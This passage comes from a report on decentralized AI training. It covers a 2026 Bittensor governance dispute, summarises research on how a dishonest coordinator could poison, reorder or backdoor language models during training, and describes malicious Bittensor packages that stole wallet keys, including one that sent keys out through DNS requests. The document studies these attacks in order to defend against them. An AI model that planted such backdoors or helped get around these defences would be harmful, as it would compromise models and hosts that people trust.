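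Finally, control of the network includes control of the software that people install to use it. On April 2, a week before the dispute, the foundation transferred nine repositories, including the main programming library and command-line tool, to a new organization called Latent 11. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) describes this as handing over Bittensor's only client implementation. The transfer was sensitive because a Bittensor package had been used in a 2024 theft, covered two sections below. In July Bittensor began releasing the library, the tool and the chain's code together, so it is unclear how much Latent 11 still controls.

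### Dare's charges and Steeves's answers

Sam Dare, Covenant AI's founder, announced the departure on X late on April 9, New York time. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes his main charge, that Steeves "maintains effective control over the triumvirate" and deploys changes whenever he chooses. Dare also made four specific accusations, and The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves answered them the next day.

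| Dare's accusation | Steeves's answer | What is confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant AI's subnets | He can't suspend emissions. He sold some of the subnets' tokens, which affected emissions as anyone's sale would | Steeves admits the sales. No public evidence of a suspension order |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its own channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting "genuine, honest criticism", then restored the ability | Both say Steeves restricted Dare's moderation. They disagree about how far and why |
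| He deprecated the subnets' infrastructure (declared it obsolete) | He didn't know what this meant. Dare had deprecated his own channels | Nothing independent |
| He timed large token sales to put pressure on the company | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams | The sales took place. Their effect and motive remain disputed |

When asked about emissions, Steeves said he had no privileges "beyond what normal TAO holders have", which may be true of his own account. But he did not respond to Dare's charge that he controlled the Triumvirate, which can change how the chain calculates emissions. If the charge was true, Steeves had much more power than he acknowledged.

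There is little evidence that Steeves used his power to stop the emissions. A sudo order to do so should have left a trace on the public chain, but neither The Block nor the cryptocurrency sites that followed the dispute cite such a transaction. Dare could have strengthened his case considerably by pointing to one.

Steeves also said he sold because Covenant AI's subnets "were not running" and were burning nearly all their emissions. This is plausible, since Covenant AI had finished Covenant-72B by March. If he was right, participants were already earning almost nothing on those subnets before he sold, but he could still have wanted to pressure Dare.

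Steeves put the sales at less than 1% of his investment in Dare's teams. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026) reports that a supporter, the owner of subnet 51, put them at roughly 5% of Steeves's token holdings. Both figures could be correct, but neither shows how much the sales affected emissions, because that depended on their size relative to everyone else's trading, which neither man gave.

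Steeves had stepped down as the foundation's chief executive earlier in the year. TAO Daily's *Const Follows the Satoshi Arc, Steps Down as CEO of OpenTensor Foundation* (Const is his online name) quotes him as saying "not much will change" and that he would still join the same calls. His statement supports Dare's claim that Steeves remained influential, but it doesn't show that he could direct two of the three key holders.

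The owner of subnet 51 also claimed that Steeves had built the first version of Templar and given Dare its owner key for free. If so, Covenant AI owed its position on the chain to the man it later accused. Several other subnet owners publicly rejected Dare's account, according to TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*. They knew the network well but had a strong interest in defending it, because their tokens lose value when confidence in Bittensor falls.

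### The sale on the way out

Dare's critics in turn accused him of selling his subnet tokens as he left. TAO Daily cites on-chain records of two transfers within hours of the announcement, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, together worth about $10 million. The chain confirms the transfers but does not show who owns the wallet, which members of the Bittensor community attributed to Dare. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder*, published the next day, says nobody had independently verified the sale and Dare had not commented on it.

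TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement, and Templar's token lost almost 63% in a day. No one can say how much of the fall came from the sale and how much from the news. People who had contributed computing power to subnet 3 and kept their tokens could lose a lot of money when the organizer left, even though nobody had touched their machines or the model.

### What the participants could keep

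When Covenant AI left Bittensor, it took its team and much of its code. Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit* (2026), an independent blog post, notes that a later Templar competition was in a GitHub organization that Covenant AI, not Bittensor, controlled. The company said it would continue decentralized training elsewhere. Anyone who had already downloaded Covenant-72B could keep using it after the company left.

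Covenant AI's departure would have been much more disruptive in the middle of the run, when participants would have needed a new validator, new instructions and access to the remaining training data. They would still have had the whole model, whereas the outside participants in Pluralis-8B could not have assembled theirs even by pooling their slices.

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) claims that participants restarted all three of Covenant AI's subnets from open-source code "without a central operator". On the night of the announcement, Steeves had predicted that these would be the first subnets to run "headless". BlockEden.xyz sells blockchain infrastructure and gives no details of who restarted what, so its claim is fairly weak evidence.

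Subnet 3's later history fits the claim poorly. The subnet took the name Teutonic and announced a trillion-parameter training run for May. Teutonic-I, the model its summer competition produced, had 8.6 billion parameters, less than 1% as many. In its description of the model, dendriteholdings asks users to cite a technical report with four authors, Jacob Steeves listed first.

Subnet 3 is a poor example of participants carrying on by themselves, because Steeves, the chain's co-founder, helped lead the next project after the organizer left. His role doesn't prove Dare's accusations. Somebody had to take over, and if the owner of subnet 51 is right, Steeves knew the subnet from its beginnings.

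The subnet and its token survived, but Teutonic merged no updates, so the method used to train Covenant-72B did not continue there. It is unclear how many participants in the Covenant-72B run joined Teutonic, or who has held subnet 3's owner key since April.

Participants could in principle have left both Covenant AI and Bittensor by moving the public weights and open code to their own server. They would have needed someone to score updates and a reason for each participant to keep paying for eight B200s. Nobody seems to have tried. Covenant AI could leave more easily because it already had a team, its own repositories and, if the wallet was Dare's, about $10 million.

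### Making owners replaceable

Steeves first responded by proposing to change who can own a subnet. His proposal, called Locked Stake and later conviction, lets people lock up a subnet's tokens for a fixed period. Larger and longer commitments earn more conviction, and someone with enough of it can take the subnet from its owner. Steeves argued that investors would see well in advance if an owner was preparing to leave. Index.vn's *Bittensor plots recovery after internal drama crashes TAO token* reports his statement that the proposal was among the last things Dare worked on before leaving the Opentensor Foundation, so Dare had apparently once worked for the body he was now criticizing.

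TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported in May that a challenger would need 10% conviction to take over a subnet, that the subnet would have to be more than a year old, and that takeovers would stay disabled until a further sudo transaction. The Triumvirate would therefore decide when owners could be replaced. Bittensor lists conviction-based ownership among its July upgrades, and in August it set the threshold at 18% for a single key.

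This solves only part of the problem for a training run, because a new owner gets the subnet's settings and income but not the old organizer's repositories, storage accounts or staff. If a takeover happened during a run, one group might control participants' pay while another maintained their client. A rich outsider could also take a subnet from an organizer whom participants were happy with.

An upgrade in October gave subnet owners more power over pay by letting them change once a week how their subnet divides its emissions, as long as participants get at least 33%. Reducing the participants' share from 50% to that minimum would cut their pay by about a third. A participant renting expensive hardware could be losing money within days.

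### The vote that had not arrived

Steeves also promised that the chain itself would have a new governance system by the summer. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated on August 3, sets out two stages. In the first, one of up to 20 selected proposers submits a change, and the Triumvirate has seven days to approve it by two votes out of three. In the second, up to 32 reviewers vote during a delay of one to two days. The 16 "Building" seats go to leading subnet owners and the 16 "Economic" seats to the largest stakers. The change takes effect immediately if at least 75% vote in favour, fails if at least 51% vote against, and otherwise takes effect when the delay ends.

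If 32 different people filled the seats, stopping a change would take 17 votes, so the 16 subnet owners couldn't do it alone. The February version was stricter on the Triumvirate, with two provisions that the August plan lacks: a simple majority of either group could cancel a proposal, and each group could replace one Triumvirate member every six months.

Bittensor warned in August that the system was not yet running on the main network, and its list of upgrades up to October doesn't include a launch. Privileged changes apparently still required sudo half a year after Dare's complaint.

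Even when the new system starts, contributing computing power will not earn anyone a seat. Covenant AI could have had at most one of the Building seats, despite owning three subnets. According to TAO Daily's account of the May roadmap, the proposers could also vote to disable emissions to subnets that were clearly abusing the system. Dare had accused Steeves of disabling Covenant AI's emissions by himself, and the plan would make disabling emissions an official power.

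## Experiments on what a dishonest coordinator could do to the model

The dispute over Bittensor was about money and control, and neither side accused the other of tampering with a model. The evidence on tampering comes mostly from controlled experiments. A coordinator is software, so "dishonest" here describes whoever controls it, which may be the organizer or someone who has broken into the organizer's servers.

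In most published attacks, the organizer is honest and a participant is dishonest. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020), a survey, assumes an honest server because "a rational model manager has no interest" in damaging the model. But a manager could add a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger, and the model would still be useful. An intruder who controls the server also has different interests from the manager.

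Experiments with dishonest participants are still informative, because a coordinator can usually do at least what a participant can. If a participant can plant a backdoor from some position in the network, so can whoever runs the coordinator, provided they can take up the same position. The measured effect is then a lower bound on what they could do in that setup. In Covenant-72B, for example, the hosts did their own averaging, so a validator operator who wanted to add a harmful update would have had to register as a participant and submit it.

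### The options open to a coordinator

The table lists ways to harm a model from the coordinator's position, with an example of who had each power in a known run.

| Option | Who had the power | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adding chosen text to the training data | Covenant AI, which prepared the text for Covenant-72B | Experiments on language models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| Choosing the order of the data | In Psyche, anyone able to influence the contract's random seed | Experiments on small classifiers |
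| Altering what passes between stages | Pluralis, which had machines in every stage of Pluralis-8B | Experiments on language models, including a backdoor in one with 1 billion parameters |
| Leaving out honest updates or giving them less weight | The validator in Covenant-72B | Experiments on image and text classifiers |
| Filling places with its own or compromised participants | Pluralis, through the Authorizer | Mostly theoretical |
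| Reporting a false average | Pluralis, through the reducers | Follows from the arithmetic of averaging |
| Giving newcomers a tampered checkpoint | The validator with the largest stake in Templar-1B | Follows from how hosts join |
| Publishing weights that the run didn't produce | Any organizer | Needs no experiment |

The last option can make the others unnecessary, because a dishonest organizer can privately train a backdoor into the model after the run ends and publish the result. In Pluralis-8B, no outside participant had the full model to compare with the published one. Participants in Covenant-72B each had the full model, so anyone who had kept a copy could have noticed a swapped checkpoint, though tampering during the run would have been harder to spot. But Covenant AI did the final phase of training offline, so participants had nothing of their own to compare with that version.

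Researchers have also studied servers that manipulate which participants are selected in order to learn about someone's private data, as in *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022). This attack matters less when the training data are public.

### Choosing the training data

The strongest evidence concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker alters some of the training text to change how the model behaves. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the text or a fixed number of documents. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training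 text. These documents taught the model to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably broken down. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

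The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A participant in Covenant-72B processed nearly 12 million tokens in a single round, so the same documents would make up less than 4% of one participant's tokens for one round. This comparison only gives a sense of scale, because Souly and colleagues didn't test a model as large as Covenant-72B, or one that many hosts trained separately and then averaged.

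Participants could read the text they download, but they would be unlikely to find the poison. If the documents in Covenant-72B's training text were as long on average as the poisoned ones, there would be about 650 million of them, and 250 poisoned documents would be one in 2.6 million. Ordinary tests of ability wouldn't help much either. When the researchers planted a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, the model's scores on eight standard tests stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's.

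An organizer also has an advantage over someone who puts poisoned pages on the public web, because the organizer sets the learning rate. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo (trained the finished model further), raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

The pretraining experiments used simple backdoors. A more complicated one, such as one that makes a model misuse its tools in certain situations, might need more data. It is also unclear how well the simple backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model almost disappeared when the researchers ran a simplified version of that training, which taught the model to answer German questions in English.

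That result is reassuring only if somebody honest does the final training. A dishonest organizer could skip that phase or poison it. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

### Choosing the order of the data

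Even if the training text is clean, its order can affect the result. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and each example moves it part of the way towards a target a:

w(new) = w + η × (a − w)

Suppose w starts at 0 and the learning rate η is 0.5. An example with target 1 moves w to 0.5, and a second example with target 0 moves it back to 0.25. In the opposite order, w stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5. In general the two results differ by η², so a learning rate ten times smaller makes the difference a hundred times smaller.

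Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed how much damage an attacker could do this way. Models train on small groups of examples called batches. Changing the order of whole batches reduced one image classifier's accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, but had almost no effect on a classifier of news articles. Regrouping the examples into different batches left the image classifiers little better than random guessing. An attack during only the tenth pass through the data still left accuracy 3% lower at the hundredth pass.

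The researchers also created a backdoor without altering any images, by picking ordinary images that together changed the weights much as images containing the trigger would have. When the attacker had access to the model, this backdoor worked 91% of the time for one trigger but at most 34% for another. Backdoors made with altered images worked more than 99% of the time. The attacker who used unaltered images could repeat some and leave out others, and so had more control than one who could only change their order.

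Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in a recent follow-up, *Let the Neurons Die*. They moved 100 selected images to the front of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. After five passes through the set, accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 95.9% for normal training. They ran each version only once, so some of the difference could be chance. When they instead added 200 artificial images that all had the same label, accuracy fell to between 86% and 88% for most choices of label. Controlling the content of the data therefore seems considerably more dangerous than controlling its order.

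The order of the data may matter more when an attacker can also poison it. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, poison worked best when it was spread evenly through training. When it all came at the beginning, later clean training mostly removed the backdoor. Poison at the end worked if there was enough of it, but not if the learning rate had already fallen close to zero. An organizer knows the whole schedule in advance and can place the poison accordingly.

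None of these researchers tried to damage a large language model only by reordering clean text, so the risk to current runs is uncertain. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers show where the randomness behind their batches came from. Psyche's shared seed only partly meets this recommendation, because the seed's origin is unclear.

### Altering what passes between stages

Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed that one malicious stage in pipeline parallelism could corrupt the values it passed on and stop a language model from learning. The attack is easy to notice because the model's performance collapses. Lu and colleagues assumed that the first and last stages were "absolutely trustworthy", since they belong to the owner of the training data. In Pluralis-8B, this assumption meant trusting Pluralis.

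In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that is much harder to detect. They divided a 1-billion-parameter Llama model into four stages and gave the attacker only the second. The other three trained normally on conversations about finance. The attacker never saw the model's input or output text.

Before the run, the attacker used a public copy of the model to work out how the layers in its own stage would have to change to create a backdoor. During the run, it gradually added that change to those layers. The altered layers affected everything the stage passed on, so the attacker didn't need to tamper with individual messages.

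The researchers then gave the model harmful requests and used another AI model to judge whether its answers were safe. The trigger word reduced the share of safe answers from 80% to 6%. Fine-tuning on financial conversations had left the model answering about 20% of harmful requests even without an attack. The loss on ordinary financial conversations hardly changed, so an organizer watching only the loss would probably have missed the attack.

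The researchers next trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of them. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, simulated alignment nearly eliminated a different backdoor. The models and methods differed too much to say which result is more typical. The researchers' safety training did remove their backdoor when the attacker had added the whole change at the start instead of gradually.

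Ersoy and colleagues tested the attack on only one small model, and only in fine-tuning, where the attacker could prepare with the same starting model. The attacker also had to know which layers it would hold. An organizer could meet both requirements fairly easily, because it divides up the model and can keep every checkpoint.

The attacker also seems to have held the only copy of its stage. In the Pluralis-8B stage with 16 hosts, averaging would have reduced one contributor's change to roughly a sixteenth of its size, but Pluralis's reducers could have passed the full change to every host. SENTINEL wouldn't have protected participants from this, because it doesn't check the averaging.

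### Excluding or reweighting honest updates

A coordinator can also change a model without adding anything to it. Suppose ten participants send updates for one weight. Four trained on text in a minority language and send +0.06, while the other six send −0.01. The average is

(4 × 0.06 − 6 × 0.01) / 10 = +0.018

If the coordinator leaves out three of the four, the remaining updates cancel out:

(1 × 0.06 − 6 × 0.01) / 7 = 0

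The weight no longer moves, so the model doesn't learn what those four participants' text would have taught it. Counting each of the four updates at half weight is less obvious:

(4 × 0.5 × 0.06 − 6 × 0.01) / (4 × 0.5 + 6) = +0.0075

This is less than half the honest result, yet all ten participants still appear on the list of those whose work entered the model.

*Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of exclusion. The attacker could block traffic on the network but didn't run the server. It watched how the model's loss on one category changed from round to round, worked out which participants were helping most and blocked their updates. In a text classification task, blocking five participants reduced accuracy on the chosen category from 87% to 17%. Adding five malicious participants reduced it to zero. The researchers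 suggest that a government could use such an attack to censor a word-prediction model in a minority language.

A coordinator could do this more easily. If participants encrypted their updates, the network attacker could see only each round's combined effect. It also had to wait for the right people to take part. With 100 participants and ten chosen at random each round, seeing everyone at least once takes about 46 rounds on average. A coordinator that chooses the participants could test all 100 in ten rounds. It could also use Gauntlet's LossScore with test text on one subject to identify the participants who helped most with that subject.

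The effect would probably be much smaller in a run like Covenant-72B, though. Severi and colleagues' attack worked because a few participants held most of the useful data for the chosen category. If an organizer gives everyone a random share of the same text, no small group holds most of the data for any category. The organizer could give all the text on a subject to a few participants and then exclude them, but leaving that text out would be easier.

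Severi and colleagues also developed a defence in which the server selects helpful participants more often. It raised accuracy on the chosen category to 96%, higher than before the attack. But the defence depends on an honest server. The result also shows how strongly a server can influence a model just by choosing who takes part.

Adding participants can be as effective an attack as excluding them. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes a server that simulates large numbers of fake participants or gives preference to ones it has already compromised. If 50 of 1,000 hosts are compromised and the server draws 20 at random, it will choose one compromised host on average. A dishonest server could fill all 20 places with compromised hosts. *Lotto* (2024) proposes having each host use random numbers that others can verify to determine whether it participates, which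 brings the proportion of compromised hosts back to about what random selection would give. Random selection is harder to combine with a system like Gauntlet, which deliberately favours the best updates. As a compromise, *Lotto* proposes drawing at random from a smaller pool of suitable participants.

*zkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) and *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) propose methods for making the server prove that it combined the updates correctly. But a server can prove that it followed its rule even if the rule is unfair. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the server proves that it correctly applied its threshold for rejecting updates, but hides how many it rejected so that attackers can't learn to stay just below the threshold. This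 also prevents honest participants from knowing how many updates it rejected.

### A dishonest organizer and a hacked one

The experiments measure what someone can do with a particular power, and the result is the same whether that person is the organizer or an intruder. Organizers and intruders differ in how many of these powers they have, how long they can use them and who is likely to stop them.

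An organizer that is dishonest from the start can use almost every option in the table. It can design the run so that nobody else sees the full model or checks the averages, and give credible engineering reasons for doing so. It can tamper throughout the run and afterwards, since it also controls the final training and the published weights. The organizer's own monitoring offers no protection, because the people reading the results are the ones tampering. Protection therefore depends on participants, outside researchers and perhaps an employee willing to speak up.

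An intruder can do only what the stolen keys or servers allow. Someone who breaks into the storage holding the training text can poison the data but can't necessarily choose updates or falsify averages. A stolen password for the account that publishes the weights might let an intruder replace the finished model without touching the training run. If the intruder gets the key that signs the client software, participants' machines are also at risk, as the next section explains.

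The intruder also has to hide from the organizer, whose staff can compare files with backups, look for unfamiliar logins and investigate sudden changes in the loss. An employee acting alone has legitimate access, unlike the intruder, but also has colleagues who might notice.

A brief intrusion may be enough to plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues took versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model from different points in its training and trained each on a few batches of entirely poisoned text. Four batches were enough to create a strong backdoor, however much clean text the model had already seen. Five batches contain about 10 million tokens, less than one participant in Covenant-72B processed in a round. The other participants' updates would have diluted one poisoned participant's update, but an intruder in the shared storage could have poisoned many participants' text at once.

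In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it completely in the time they allowed. An honest organizer's continued training could therefore weaken a backdoor inserted early in a run, and an intruder would do better to attack near the end, when less clean training remains. Ersoy and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on the final safety training to remove whatever is left.

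If the organizer discovers the intrusion, it can change the keys and go back to a checkpoint from before the attack. It has to know when the attack began, because a later checkpoint may contain the backdoor and a much earlier one would discard participants' work unnecessarily. The date is difficult to establish if the intruder could also edit the logs. Participants who have kept their own dated copies of the weights and training text could help, but in a run like Pluralis-8B they would have only slices of the model, so the organizer would have to rely mostly on its own records, which may have been altered.

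## Attacks on hosts through training software

The experiments on tampering with models took place in laboratories, but thieves have already robbed participants in decentralized AI networks through software the participants installed. Anyone who can change this software can do whatever it has permission to do on a participant's computer. In the best-documented cases, thieves altered libraries that Bittensor participants use to manage their keys.

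### What training clients ask for

A training client needs more from a computer than most programs people install at home. It must use the graphics processor through a driver that runs with high privileges inside the operating system. It also downloads gigabytes of weights and exchanges data with other machines, often unattended for weeks. A container would keep the client away from most of the owner's files but would still need access to the driver.

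Most hosts in Pluralis-8B acted as workers, Avraham and colleagues' term for services that wait for requests from other machines and run their slice of the model on whatever those machines send. The host therefore has to accept connections from strangers, and a bug in the code that handles them could let an attacker in. The client reports measurements to Pluralis, such as how busy the graphics card is and how much bandwidth the host uses. Applicants also had to enter a Hugging Face access token, which a malicious client could copy. Depending on the token's permissions, a thief might be able to replace models the participant had published.

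Psyche's hosts connect to each other directly, which home routers normally prevent by dropping unsolicited messages. Nous Research gets around this with hole-punching. Two hosts send each other a message at the same moment, and each router treats the incoming message as a reply to the outgoing one. Participants don't have to change their router's settings, but other participants can now reach the client through the firewall. The connections are encrypted and each host proves its identity with a key, which stops outsiders from listening in, but the host at the other end could still be hostile. There may also be money on the machine, in the host's Solana wallet.

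A small project that pools gaming cards is much franker about the risk. Its installation page, *Connect your GPU*, tells volunteers they are about to install "software from strangers on the internet" and links each claim about the client's limits to the code behind it. One claim is that "a job contains no code". If that is true, a person who submits work can't send malware with it, which is stronger protection than BOINC gives when a project's server sends out new programs. The client's developers could still put malware in the client itself. Volunteers can follow the links to check, but reading the code is much harder than running the single command that does most of the installation.

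CrowdGPT's client code is in a GitHub repository under the account Vxtzq, and its model weights are on Hugging Face. The model's description doesn't specify how volunteers receive new versions of the client or whether anyone signs them. If volunteers download each version from GitHub, as is common for small open-source projects, someone who took over the account could add malware to the next one. The malware wouldn't be detectable with the published checksums, which cover only the weights.

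### From source code to host

Several parties handle a client before it runs on a host. Developers write the code in a repository and combine it with other people's libraries. A build system turns the result into a package, which the developers upload to an index. For software in Python, the main language of machine learning, this is usually PyPI. A participant downloads the package and every library it needs with one command. Updates may arrive the same way, and the client then loads the weights.

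The table shows what an attacker could do at each point. A dash means that none of the incidents below is an example.

| Point on the path | What an attacker could do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer's account | Publish an altered version under the real name | Bittensor's main library, 2024 |
| Library the client depends on | Alter the library and leave the client's own code clean | Bittensor's wallet library, 2026 |
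| Build system | Insert code while clean source is being turned into a package | – |
| Package index | Upload a different package under a similar name | "bitensor" and others |
| Update channel | Send malware to clients that people have already installed | – |
| Downloaded weights | Hide commands in a file that should contain only numbers | – |

An attacker needs to compromise only one of these points, and participants can see very little of the path. Someone who reads the code on GitHub will not see a change made later, when the package is uploaded to the index.

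PyPI, the package index, can't catch everything either. It reported that its administrators learned of unauthorized access to user accounts on March 31, 2024. In another case, it removed a package called yocolor, which was only the first stage of an attack. The second stage was on a separate website, so anyone who examined only the package would have missed part of the malware.

### The Bittensor theft of 2024

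On May 22, 2024, somebody used leaked login details to upload a malicious version 6.12.2 of Bittensor's library to PyPI. About six weeks later, a thief emptied wallets whose keys the malicious version had collected. Manifold, a company that helped trace the money, explains the code and the route the stolen money took in *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024). The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) reports the Opentensor Foundation's account.

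The attacker changed only the file that handles wallets. A Bittensor user has two kinds of key. The coldkey controls most of the user's money and usually stays locked, while the hotkey is for routine operations. Both are normally stored in files on the user's computer. When a user unlocked either key, the library called a new function with the harmless-sounding name "validate". This function sent the key to a web address at opentensor.io, which resembled the foundation's real site, opentensor.ai. It ignored any error in sending the key and then returned the key to the program, so the user's command worked normally.

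A password on the key file gave no protection, because the library took the key after the user had typed the password to decrypt it.

The foundation had a chance to notice the attack on the first day. It tried to release its own version 6.12.2 at about 21:30 UTC, after the false one had gone up. PyPI doesn't let anyone upload the same file twice, so the release script produced an error. Manifold suggests the staff may have missed the error because they were busy with a long upgrade of the chain. No automatic check before the release compared the new version number with those already on PyPI.

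These are the main events, in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| May 22 | An attacker uploads the false version |
| May 22 to 29 | Users who download the library in this period are at risk |
| July 2, 19:06 | The thief starts emptying wallets |
| 19:20 | The thief starts moving TAO across a bridge, a service that transfers tokens to another blockchain |
| 19:26 | The foundation notices unusual transfers |
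| 19:31 | Manifold and the bridge's team shut the bridge down |
| 19:41 | The foundation puts the validators behind a firewall, which stops transactions |
| July 5 | The foundation is still working to restore the chain |

The thief took about 32,000 TAO, worth roughly $8 million. The first two transfers across the bridge, totaling 3,000 TAO, reached the thief's address on Ethereum. The thief couldn't tell that the bridge had closed and sent another 10,000 TAO (about $2.5 million at the time), which got stuck there. Manifold admits its quick reaction was mostly a matter of "right place & right time".

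The number of people who lost money is unclear. The foundation believed that the theft affected users who had downloaded the library in that week in May and had then staked, delegated or transferred tokens. Manifold writes that "large validators" were among the victims. Rekt's *Bittensor* says that the investigator ZachXBT may have linked the thief to an earlier theft, on June 1, of more than 28,000 TAO from one holder, then worth $11.2 million. The date is consistent with a link, since the false version had been collecting keys for up to ten days by then. If the link is real, the total loss was more than twice the figure usually reported.

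It is also uncertain how quickly the chain stopped. According to the foundation's times, the shutdown came only 35 minutes after the first theft, while Rekt writes that the thief was active for three hours. The Block reported on the morning of July 4 that the last transaction had taken place around 35 hours earlier. Counted back from publication, that would be shortly after midnight on July 3, about five hours after the foundation's shutdown, but The Block may have counted the hours some time before it published.

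The shutdown kept everyone on the network from moving their tokens for at least two days, including people who had never installed the false version. ChainCatcher (2024) reports that on July 5 the foundation was still trying to make sure that no more wallets were at risk before it restarted the chain. TAO also lost about 15% of its value. But without the shutdown the thief could have continued emptying wallets, and the shutdown was possible only because of the central control that Dare complained about in 2026.

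Stolen keys could also have given the thief influence over models. A Bittensor validator signs its scores, so anyone with the right key can submit scores in its name and, in a run like Templar-1B, perhaps influence which updates enter the model. The 2024 thief seems to have wanted only money, but an attacker who wanted to tamper with a model could steal a validator's keys in the same way and use them without taking tokens, which would alert the owner.

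### The altered wallet library of 2026

The foundation promised better checks after the theft, but less than two years later an attacker got another malicious package onto PyPI under an official Bittensor name. Likhith (2026) compared the altered wallet library with the previous version in *bittensor-wallet 4.0.2 Compromised on PyPI*. The altered version was available from 05:06 UTC on March 15, 2026, until the maintainers withdrew it at 12:06 on March 17. That is 55 hours, though Likhith gives the duration as about 48.

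As in 2024, the library sent keys to the attacker when the user unlocked them, but this time the malicious code was much better hidden. The 2024 code was readable Python that sent keys over an unencrypted connection, while the 2026 code was part of a compiled Rust component and the web addresses inside it were scrambled. The newer code did nothing if any of several analysis tools were running or if the computer had been on for less than 20 minutes, which is typical of the temporary machines that security researchers use.

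The malware then encrypted the key so that only the attacker could read it, and labelled it as a coldkey or a hotkey. It had several ways to send the key out. The most unusual one relied on DNS, which computers use to look up website addresses. The malware cut the encrypted key into pieces and, for each piece, requested the address of a website whose name began with that piece. The requests went to the attacker's own name server, which only had to record the names. A firewall that blocked ordinary web traffic might still let these requests through. In Likhith's test, sending one key took 28 requests.

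Likhith works for StepSecurity, which sells the network monitoring tool he used for this test. He had to remove the malware's check for researchers before the malware would run. But his findings about the code don't depend on the tool, and anyone with a copy of the package could repeat the comparison.

The attacker altered only the package on PyPI and left the public code on GitHub unchanged, so a participant could have read every line on GitHub and still installed the malware. The attacker also removed the build step that produces a signed record of where a package comes from. Anyone who required this record would have rejected the package, but most people don't check for one. Socket, another security company, was the first to flag the package, using an automatic scanner.

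Likhith doesn't say how the attacker gained access or how many people lost keys. A catalogue entry titled *bittensor-wallet* gives the cause as a compromised account or stolen login details. It also lists zero user impact, which might only mean that nobody had reported a figure. The damage may have gone beyond wallets, since Likhith advises victims to replace any GitHub tokens and cloud passwords on the same machine.

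The speed of updates makes a large difference to how many hosts a bad release reaches. Suppose each host updates once every T hours, at a random time, and the release stays up for L hours. If L is less than T, the share of hosts that install it is

share = L / T

If hosts update once a month (every 720 hours), a malicious release that stays available for 55 hours reaches about 8% of them. If they update daily, it reaches all of them. The false version of 2024, which was a danger for about a week, would have reached roughly a quarter of the hosts that update monthly. Automatic updates therefore increase this risk, but they also deliver fixes sooner. An organizer that makes every host run the newest official client, as Pluralis could through the Authorizer, takes away participants' choice of when to update.

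### Packages with similar names

Some thieves upload a package of their own under a name that resembles a popular one and wait for somebody to mistype the popular name, which requires no access to anyone's account. SafeDep's *Multiple Malicious Python Packages Targeting Bittensor Crypto Developers* lists five such uploads under four names: "bitensor", "bittenso", "bittenso-cli" and "qbittensor". When a user tried to stake tokens, the packages' altered staking function sent them to the attacker's wallet. The packages didn't steal keys. The look-alike BOINC servers of 2024 also relied on names that closely resembled the real ones.

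Other malicious packages offer a supposedly new tool instead of imitating the name of an existing one, so there is no misspelling to notice. In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5489* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, described a package called "bittensor-emission-tracker". It was presented as a tool for tracking how fast subnets burned their emissions, but it contained a hidden program that watched the clipboard, which people often use to copy and paste wallet addresses and recovery phrases. Two days later, OSV's *MAL-2026-5680* (2026) listed "bittensor-burn-message", also aimed at wallet holders. That package came with the details of an account on Telegram, a messaging service, and prevented users from changing them.

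Neither OSV nor SafeDep gives a number of victims, and there may have been very few. The packages are better evidence of what attackers are looking for than of how many people they harmed. In the spring of 2026, people argued publicly about subnets that burned their emissions, and by June thieves were using the subject as bait. People who earned money on the network, including host owners, were the most likely to install such a tool.

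### Weights that run code

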